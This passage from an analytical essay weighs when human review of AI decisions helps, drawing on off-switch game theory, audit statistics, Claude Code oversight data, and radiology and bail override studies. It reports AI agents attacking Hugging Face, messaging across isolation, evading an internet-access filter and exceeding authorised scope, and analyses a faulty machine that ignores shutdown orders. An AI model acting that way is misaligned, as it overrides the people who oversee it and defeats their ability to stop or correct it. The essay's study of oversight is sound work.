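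The result also depends on the stakes. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, acting with a 95% chance of being right yields only 4.5 on average, while asking the fallible person yields about 8. Asking remains better until that chance reaches almost 99%. A machine that can do serious damage should therefore keep asking for longer, even if the person it asks makes more mistakes than it does.

Asking a person helps only if their answer depends on whether the action is good. If they pressed the off switch at random, the machine would do at least as well by choosing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

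They assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 10% of the time when an action would gain or lose 10 points would err about 45% of the time at 1 point and 1.2% at 20. That may be true of everyday choices, but higher stakes do not make an ambiguous case easier. A reviewer who must decide whether to send the police to the person who wrote "it ends tonight" will try hard but may have too little information to get it right.

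A person's time also has a cost. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) derives a rule for a simple version of the game in which it does. The machine should ask if

chance of harm × (harm prevented − cost of checking) > cost of asking.

If the harm counts as a loss of 10, checking as a loss of 1 and asking as a loss of 0.5, the machine should ask when the chance of harm is above about 5.6%. More review is justified when it takes less effort, so an agency that makes its files easier to check can justify keeping people involved for longer.

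In the original off-switch game, the person knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and gives the person and the machine different partial views of the situation. Even a reviewer who reasons perfectly may then stop a good action because she can't see what makes it safe. Before an agency abandons review for this reason, it should try showing the reviewer the information the system has.

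### Machines that are confidently wrong

The calculation works only if the machine estimates the odds correctly. If it puts them at 95% when they are really 60%, it will act, which yields 2 on average, when asking the fallible person would have yielded 5. The same overconfidence undermines deferral, but it is more dangerous in a machine that can prevent people from stopping it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the off-switch argument fails for this reason. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. The software represents her interests correctly in nine machines out of ten, but in the tenth a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the machine values the −50 outcome at +54.

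The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because its software values that action at 2 or 54 and the safe one at 1. The fault and the disaster coincide 5% of the time, which takes 2.5 points off her average result. The other 95% can add at most 1.9 points, so she loses overall whatever she does. Letting her order a shutdown does not help, because the software rates the action as good whether it is worth 2 or 54, and the faulty machine ignores that order too.

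Carey found that a hard-coded stop solves the problem in this example. If the machine must shut down when told to, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gains her 0.9 points on average. But this fails if the machine can get around the stop. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down doesn't work either, because machines without faults would then switch themselves off too. He concluded that the results of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

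Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), found that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Carey objects that designers can't guarantee the machine will be uncertain about the right things. A company that wants to loosen review should therefore keep a separate way to stop the system that works even if the system's idea of a good outcome is wrong.

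A machine that always obeys people will carry out their mistaken orders too. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to work out what the person wants. They proved that if the person sometimes errs, the second robot does better on average, provided that its model of the person is right. The worse the person's judgement, the more this robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

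A system that can override a person's orders may lose its advantage over an obedient one if its model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about. Suppose a benefits system has learned that good decisions are quick and follow the rules, but its model doesn't include the distress that a wrong refusal causes. A caseworker tells it to hold a refusal until she has phoned the claimant. The system treats her order as a mistake because the only effect its model includes is the delay. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little when its model lacks relevant considerations, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant ones. They wanted robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

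### How many audits it takes

An agency that wants to know whether a system deserves more autonomy has to check a random sample of the system's decisions. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so an agency that finds no errors in n cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

Three hundred clean audits therefore let the agency claim an error rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 clean audits, which would take a caseworker checking 200 files a day about six years. If the agency finds one error in 300 cases, it can only claim a rate below about 1.6%. To claim 1%, it would then need about 474 cases with no more than one error.

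These figures assume that the auditor notices every mistake. If she catches only half, 300 clean audits support only the claim that the error rate is below 2%. Auditors who lose their skill or attention, as some reviewers do, would make a system look safer than it is.

A random sample also contains few ambiguous cases, which matter most here. If one case in ten is ambiguous, 300 audits include about 30 ambiguous ones. Even if the AI made no errors on those 30, its error rate on ambiguous cases could still be nearly 10%. The agency has to sample ambiguous cases separately before it stops reviewing them.

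The agency may then find that a clean audit record is impossible. Suppose a pool of caseworkers would split 70 to 30 on each ambiguous claim. Even if the system always sides with the majority, an auditor picked at random from that pool will disagree with it 30% of the time. Two auditors would disagree with each other 42% of the time, so the agency can test whether the system disagrees with auditors less often than they disagree among themselves. Passing this test would show that the system decides much as caseworkers do, but not that the caseworkers are right.

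A low error rate per step does not make an agent reliable over a long task. *From Determinism to Delegation* gives the probability of completing a task as pⁿ, where each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks without a mistake, it must get about 99.99% of steps right. Supporting that figure would take 30,000 audits of single steps with no errors found. Real agents can do better than the formula predicts by noticing and repairing their own mistakes, or worse when one mistake causes several more. Auditing whole tasks is therefore more informative than multiplying per-step success rates.

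### Why old audits expire

An audit describes the system and the cases that existed at the time of the audit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists ordinary changes that can break a working agent, such as a database moving or a tool sending data in a new format. The supplier may also replace the model, so *Soei* proposes retesting an agent after an upgrade and demoting it if necessary.

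The cases change too. A recession may bring an agency many self-employed claimants, a group it rarely saw before. If they make up 5% of new claims and almost none of the audited ones, the agency can learn almost nothing about them from the old audits. Claimants and their advisers may also learn which phrases lead to approval, so wording that used to indicate real hardship no longer does.

Norms can change even if the cases stay the same. If a court rules that caring for a sick parent counts as exceptional hardship, refusals that auditors marked as correct last year would now be mistakes, and an unchanged system would keep making them. This problem is worse for ambiguous cases, because their answers depend more on how people currently read a rule or weigh competing values.

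An agency that audits 300 cases a month can keep its evidence for a 1% error rate up to date. At that pace, showing a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 83 years of unchanged conditions. Most agencies will therefore never get direct evidence of very low error rates on changing cases. They can still allow more autonomy where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and rely on other safeguards elsewhere. Auditing has no natural end, so human input can shrink a great deal without reaching zero.

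### How the division of labour has moved

Chess is the usual example of a partnership in which the human share kept shrinking. In 1998, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

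In a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the computers, and thought a good process had mattered more than a strong player. For years people cited this result as proof that a human with a computer beats a computer alone.

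Chess programs continued to improve, and a player who overrules a leading one today will usually make the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, leaving people little to add. Chess was well suited to this move away from human input because every game has an undisputed result and programs can play millions of games. Ambiguous decisions about people have no such clear result, so human reviewers could remain useful there for longer, but it will also be harder to tell when they no longer are.

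Software development offers more recent data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, a tool in which the company's AI model edits files and runs programs. By default, users had to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

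Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but not every interruption is a safety check. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start.

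On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles the off-switch game, in which the machine asks more when it is less sure. However, Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study covers only Anthropic's products, and the company used Claude itself to classify the data.

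In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most individual approvals in Claude Code with an automated check. A second AI system examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

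Users had been approving 97% of the requests. To find out how carefully people read them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the automated check stopped 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't risking their own projects, so developers at work may be more careful. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check blocks safe ones, and Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run longer without stopping. But the difference is large, and it supports the staged view in that people added little by approving single steps. They were much more active when reviewing plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposed. Some of those rejections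 were probably changes of mind, but a plan gives a person something to judge, which one line of code among hundreds often does not.

The check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. In an earlier report, the company imagined a future in which AI does most AI development while people set the direction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a company of 100 people could then do the work of 100,000. Those 100 people could not review most individual decisions, so they would have to rely on rules, audits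 and other AI systems.

### When developers took autonomy back

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

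Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In another incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

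These incidents happened in testing and training, so they don't show how often released products fail. Both companies withdrew autonomy at considerable cost, as the staged view requires, but they could do so only after someone had noticed the problem. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. *Soei*'s automatic demotion would have the same limitation, because it depends on measurements that detect the failure.

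The attack also shows a weakness in the audit arithmetic. The 3/n rule treats audited cases as independent, but when hundreds of copies of one model can influence one another, a single failure can spread to most of them on the same day. A long record of successes is little evidence against that risk. An agency that uses one model to decide all its claims has a milder version of the problem. If the model misreads a rule, the error affects every claimant to whom the rule applies, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects only her own files.

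### What developers say about loosening oversight

In *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, Anthropic says that during "the current period of development" its models should prioritize not undermining human oversight over their other ethical principles. They may object to an order or decline to take part, but they should not resist when people with proper authority tell them to stop.

In the constitution, Anthropic asks for this even when the model is confident in its own reasoning, because training may have given the model flawed values that it does not recognise as flawed. This partly answers Carey, since it does not rely on the model being uncertain. But Carey wanted a small stop mechanism that engineers could verify separately, whereas Anthropic tries to instil this disposition through training, which it admits is imperfect.

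Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as research and infrastructure allow it to trust Claude's judgement in more situations, and to loosen its safety requirements as researchers get better at aligning and interpreting models. Some of its reasons for caution now concern Claude's situation more than its ability. Claude often sees only part of the context, cannot always check what people tell it or consult a colleague, and may repeat one mistake across many conversations. Better access to information could remove some of these limits without any improvement in the model.

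OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behaviour, puts more weight on instructions. The September 2025 version requires models to act within a scope of autonomy shared with the user, including limits on side effects and time, and not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. A user can widen the scope for a particular task, so autonomy can grow one task at a time without a general judgement that the model has earned it. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed on this point.

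A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* describes an argument for preferring OpenAI's approach. A model with long-term goals might conclude that it must evade human control for the greater good, whereas a model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. But Milli and colleagues' results show that an obedient model repeats the mistakes of the people who instruct it.

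OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A more capable model therefore faces stricter conditions, whereas a coding agent under *Soei* faces looser ones as its results improve. The two approaches are compatible if capability is distinguished from reliability, because a model can become better at hacking without becoming better at staying within its instructions.

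After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Neither that statement nor Anthropic's constitution gives an error rate or test result that would justify looser oversight. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic also wants the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, so that research and institutions can catch up. But each company still decides for itself when its models can be trusted with more freedom, and it profits from giving them that freedom. Targets published in advance, like those in *Soei*, would let outsiders check whether the evidence came before the decision.

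## Do people improve the decisions they override?

The four views of human review differ on whether people make decisions more accurate, whether machines can infer what someone intends, whether a system can detect its own uncertainty, and whether accuracy is all that matters. The first question is the easiest to test. Researchers can compare a person, a machine and the two together on the same cases, or check what happened after professionals overrode a machine's decisions at work.

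In a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If a caseworker overrides 100 recommendations and is right 60 times, her agency makes 20 more correct decisions than if she had followed the AI every time. If she is right only 40 times, it makes 20 fewer. Her overrides can lower accuracy even if her overall record is excellent, because that record includes the cases in which she agreed with the AI.

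### Averages from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so their joint performance depended largely on when the person followed the AI and when they overrode it.

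The researchers tested whether the pair beat the person alone, which they call augmentation, and whether it beat the better of the two alone, or synergy. The experiments had measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so they converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. For example, if caseworkers average 70 correct files out of 100 alone and 75 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5.

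Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. In the caseworker example, the pair would score 6.4 points above the person alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two. An agency free to choose would therefore have done better, on average, to leave the work to whichever of the two was better alone. But if the law requires a person to decide, the realistic alternative is a person without AI, and the AI helped compared with that.

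The synergy average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were better than the AI, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better. One team in the analysis ran several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI system, and two of those tasks together show both patterns.

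| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. On the hotel reviews, poor judgement about trust lowered participants' accuracy. If participants and the AI made their mistakes independently, they would disagree about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. A participant who always accepted the AI's answer would score 73%. Participants actually scored 69%, so on that assumption they must have settled only about 60% of the disagreements correctly.

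Synergy also varied by type of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, though the 0.19 itself could be due to chance. Nearly all the decisions in dispute here, from bail to benefits, are choices between fixed options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference to synergy.

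Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53. Synergy was −0.35, based on the 171 results that included a score for the AI alone. The true average synergy could plausibly lie between −0.52 and −0.18, compared with −0.39 to −0.07 for the 2024 estimate. Because these ranges overlap so much, the larger loss does not show that people have become a greater hindrance as AI has improved.

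Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a consistent result from an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, the reverse of automation bias. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist and an AI have both noticed the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little, and a radiologist who treats it as an independent second opinion counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to a person or to the AI,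 rather than to a person assisted by AI.

### What the averages leave open

*AutoAnalysis* itself relied on AI agents under human supervision. The agents searched the literature, narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and an agent built on a different family of models checked further samples. By the 3/n rule for audits, the error rate could be nearly 10% even if a check of 30 papers found no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks as a sanity check and warn that models from different families may make the same errors. They also excluded work that had not passed peer review, so the newest models are probably underrepresented.

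A bigger limitation is that the experiments differ so much from one another. The I² statistic estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. For synergy, it was 97.7% in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one. The range from −0.52 to −0.18 therefore describes the average across dissimilar experiments, and the effect in a particular hospital or benefits office could easily fall outside it in either direction.

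An average over all cases is also a poor measure of how reviewers do on the ambiguous ones. Suppose that caseworkers reviewing an AI system's decisions make 15 of 900 clear cases worse and 5 of 100 ambiguous ones better. Overall, they worsen ten more decisions than they improve, so a study that reported only the total would find no synergy. The agency should still have them review the ambiguous cases, but not the clear ones.

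Experimenters also favour tasks with clear right answers, such as identifying a bird's species, so the pooled results are mostly about difficult cases rather than ambiguous ones. A participant usually has the same information as the AI and cannot phone anyone to find out more, which removes one of the main reasons for having a human reviewer. Records of overrides from real workplaces avoid some of these problems.

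### Disputed lung scans

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and doctors look for one with a CT scan. Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, used Aidoc software to read 32,501 of these scans between September 2021 and February 2023. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the radiologists who signed the reports agreed with the software on 97.8% of the scans. Chest imaging specialists then reviewed the roughly 700 disagreements and found that the radiologist had been right in 88.7% and the AI in 11.3%. The radiologists' overrides therefore produced about 550 more correct readings than accepting the AI's answers would have.

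An earlier figure for the same scans was less favorable. In *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, Liz Carey reported on a December 2024 conference talk in which the Northwell team counted 708 disagreements and judged the radiologist right in 545 of them, or 77%.

Most of the change between the two figures concerns clots that only the AI had flagged. At the conference, the team said that 37% of those flags were correct, or about 94 clots. In the published results, 14.4% were correct, or fewer than 30. The team evidently revised its verdicts, or how it sorted the disagreements, before publication. The published figure is better to use because it is later and peer-reviewed. Even so, the ratio of right to wrong overrides rose from about three to one to about eight to one without any new scans.

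Because of that sensitivity, it matters who decided. The adjudicators were radiologists in Northwell's own quality programme, ruling on whether their colleagues or a machine had been right. They had more specialised training than many of the radiologists they were checking, and a clot is visible on a scan, unlike a defendant's future conduct. But they may share their colleagues' reading habits, including ones that lead to mistakes.

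They also reviewed only disagreements. If the radiologist and the AI both missed a clot, or both saw one that wasn't there, nobody checked the case again. The radiologists saw the AI's output before they signed, so a false alarm that one of them accepted counts as agreement. The 88.7% therefore measures how good the radiologists' overrides were, but not how many overrides they should have made and didn't.

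Counting right and wrong overrides also treats all mistakes as equally bad. When radiologists reported a clot that the AI had not flagged, adjudicators upheld them 89.8% of the time, so they found about nine clots for every false alarm they added, which is plainly worthwhile. When radiologists rejected a flag, adjudicators upheld them 85.6% of the time, so they avoided about six false alarms for every clot they dismissed. A missed clot can kill, while unnecessary blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding. If a missed clot does more than six times as much harm as a needless treatment, accepting all the rejected flags would have been better for patients. Rejecting them could still have been the better choice if the dismissed clots were smaller and less dangerous than most.

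Northwell had no group of radiologists working without AI, so its figures cannot show how much the software helped. Another study of AI triage for these scans made that comparison. According to Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists missed 12.3% of clots without AI and 6.1% with it, and their overall accuracy was 97.6% without AI and 98.6% with it. The article describes these rates as similar.

### Learning or complacency

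Radiologists in a second hospital system overrode the AI less often as they got used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for suspected clots, from before and after the hospitals began introducing an AI tool in 2019. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year, the rate had fallen to about 12%, and it then roughly levelled off.

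Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may have developed automation bias. Or the hospital's incentives may have encouraged them to agree, because a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag is easy to blame.

Throughout the five years, radiologists on average reported a clot in 2 to 3% of the scans that the AI had cleared. If they had become complacent in general, they should have stopped finding clots that the AI missed. This is only moderate evidence against complacency, because the median radiologist's rate did fall and a minority who often disagreed with the AI kept the average up.

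The median radiologist's rejection rate for flags fell from around 20% to zero. This may not mean rubber-stamping, because most of these radiologists read few such scans. The median was about five a month with the AI in use, which would produce about seven flags a year. Someone who would reject 12% of flags in the long run has a 41% chance of rejecting none of seven. The most sceptical radiologists became more trusting at first and then less so. The 95th-percentile rejection rate fell from 65% to 30% by the second year and was back to about 50% by the fifth.

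The hospitals' software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image in which the AI had found a clot. Those who did this least (for about 8% of flags) and those who did it most (about 45%) each agreed with 81% of the AI's flags, while those in between (about 26%) agreed with 91%. Radiologists who moved the cursor least may have been ignoring the tool, and those who moved it most may have been checking it closely, yet both groups rejected flags equally often. A rejection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how carefully someone is reviewing.

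Later scans of the same patients don't clearly show whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. Among patients scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had found a clot that the AI had not, neither saw a clot on the second scan in 54% of cases. This could equally mean that the radiologist had been wrong or that treatment had worked. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both still saw one in only 36% of the patients who came back. Among patients whose radiologist had rejected a flag from the AI, 31% later had a clot that both could see. Some of those were presumably clots that the radiologist had wrongly dismissed, and others may have formed in the meantime. The percentages correspond to only about 26 patients, too few to compare one year with another.

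Death rates don't show whether the overrides helped, either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* describes them as roughly unchanged, although the share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1% after the tool was introduced. The patients also changed. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and the later period includes the pandemic.

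The steady rate of finding missed clots slightly favours learning over complacency. A proper test would need adjudicators, as at Northwell, and years of records. The adjudicators would also have to review the flags that radiologists accepted, because automation bias can lead radiologists to accept false alarms. A hospital could have specialists read a random sample of accepted and rejected flags from each year, without telling them what the AI or the first radiologist had concluded. Over the years, the share of rejections that were correct would rise if the radiologists had been learning, and the share of accepted flags that were false alarms would rise if they had become complacent.

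### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Many American bail judges see an algorithm's estimate of the risk a defendant poses and can override it. Checking those overrides is harder than checking a scan, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them get into trouble. An algorithm would also have released 80, but ten of those are people the judge kept in jail. We don't know how those ten would have behaved, so we can't count the algorithm's mistakes and compare them with the judge's. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decisions being studied also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank has the same problem when it turns down loan applicants, since it can't observe whether they would have repaid.

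In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the differences between lenient and strict judges to compare an algorithm's decisions with those of judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100, a strict one releases 80, and they receive similar cases. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct they know, and have the algorithm jail the ten it rates as riskiest. They then compare the conduct of the remaining 80 with that of the 80 the strict judge released. In one simulation with New York City data, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges tend to respond to "noise" as if it were a signal.

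That comparison was between judges and an algorithm they had not seen. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied what happened when judges had the recommendation and rejected it. Its data come from a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt such an algorithm. Bail judges there could legally consider only whether a defendant was likely to miss court or be arrested again.

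The researchers took all the defendants whose risk score fell below a certain cut-off. Judges received cases more or less at random, but some released more of this group than others. If misconduct among the people released was 12% for judges who released 70% of the group and 14% for judges who released 90%, extending the line suggests 15% for a judge who released everyone. That 15% is the estimated misconduct rate for an algorithm that released the whole group. The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs and compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because otherwise a judge could look skilled just by jailing more people.

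On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing whom to override at random. The method depends on how the researchers extend the line, but they got similar results when they extended it in other ways and when they counted only arrests for violent crime.

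The successful judges were hard to identify from their background. They had similar politics to the other judges and about as much experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their success seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

To test this, the researchers built a statistical model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts in the file. The successful judges did better than the model of their decisions, so whatever they added in court was useful. The less successful judges did worse than their model because departing from their usual practice made their decisions worse. Replacing them with the model would have reduced misconduct in the city.

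The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also reacted to vivid events, jailing more low-risk defendants after a hearing for someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This did not detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the successful judges did. The successful judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and they more often ordered treatment or counselling.

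These successful judges are the best evidence so far for Meehl's broken-leg argument. Some people can tell a decisive fact from a hunch, as the argument requires, but in this city only one judge in ten did it well enough to beat the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other work. Hiring managers who often overruled a recommendation ended up with worse staff. Doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat usually had no measurable justification. However, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

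A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Her results fit the idea that the recommendation protects judges, who can point to it if a defendant they released commits a crime. In any record of human review, including those from hospitals, some of the agreement may come from reviewers protecting themselves in this way.

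### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The radiologists at Northwell were right in nearly nine out of ten overrides, while nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm. The results differ partly because the radiologists' overrides were scored by other radiologists, and the judges' decisions were scored by what happened afterward. A panel of senior judges reading the bail files might well have approved most of the overrides, since they would probably have found the same facts alarming.

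The tasks also differ. A clot is already on the scan when the radiologist looks, but whether a defendant will appear in court in three months depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag may find out when the patient returns. A judge can find out that she released someone she should have jailed, but she has the same selective labels problem as the researchers and can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Over the years, this is likely to make her too cautious without making her any better at telling defendants apart.

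The radiologists overrode the AI on about 2% of scans, while the judges in the bail study overrode theirs frequently. But good and bad judges overrode the AI at similar rates, so a cap on overrides would have stopped helpful ones along with harmful ones.

The experiments and the court records agree more closely on what a useful override requires: the person must know something relevant to the outcome that the system has not already taken into account. A caseworker meets this condition if she overrides a refusal after phoning the claimant and learning that a suspicious payment was a loan. She does not meet it if she refuses a claim because another claimant was caught cheating the day before, or because she gives extra weight to an employment gap that the system has already considered. Even if the system is better than she is at judging everything in the file, she can still improve its decisions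 by overriding them only when she has relevant facts that the file lacks.

This condition can stop holding. If the agency starts feeding notes of phone calls into the system, the caseworker's advantage shrinks, and overrides that used to help may begin to do harm. None of these studies tested a current language model that could read everything the judge or radiologist could read.

It also applies only where an override can turn out to be right or wrong. If caseworkers disagree only about what "exceptional" means, an agency can check whether each of them applies her reading consistently and can defend it, but it can't count the decision in her accuracy score.

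Where outcomes do exist, an agency should measure each reviewer separately, since the bail results suggest that a few good reviewers may account for a good average or be hidden by a bad one. The agency needs about 150 of a caseworker's overrides to tell whether she is right 60% of the time or only half the time, which takes about nine months if she makes four a week. Having her write down the reason for each override would also show whether she relied on a new fact or on something already in the file.

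The agency would also have a selective labels problem, because when a reviewer overrides the system and refuses a claim, nobody learns whether the claimant would have met the conditions of the benefit. The agency could find out by paying a small random sample of the claims that reviewers want to refuse. Some of those payments would be undeserved, but a benefits office could tolerate that. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random to check its judges' decisions.

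## Can machines tell what a person feels and intends?

A caseworker who phones a claimant to ask whether a payment was a loan may also notice that he is frightened or hiding something. Many people think a machine can't notice such things. If they are right, human review has a value that records of overridden scans don't show.

This belief combines four abilities. Someone who reads the message "it ends tonight" can identify the sender's emotion from its signs, such as despair in the wording. The reader can also infer the cause, such as a separation, predict what the sender will do next, or share some of the sender's distress.

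Understanding what a person feels, sympathizing with them and predicting what they will do don't always go together. A con artist can tell that a widow is lonely, and why, without feeling sorry for her, and a father can share his daughter's misery without knowing what she will do.

Different decisions need different abilities. A company deciding whether to send help tonight mainly needs a prediction. The person's emotion and its cause are evidence for that prediction and help the company choose what kind of help to send. A benefits agency deciding whether hardship is "exceptional" mainly needs to know the cause. Neither decision obviously requires anyone to feel anything, although some philosophers dispute this.

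### Emotional intelligence tests

Language models do well on written tests about emotions. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people who had taken the tests in earlier studies.

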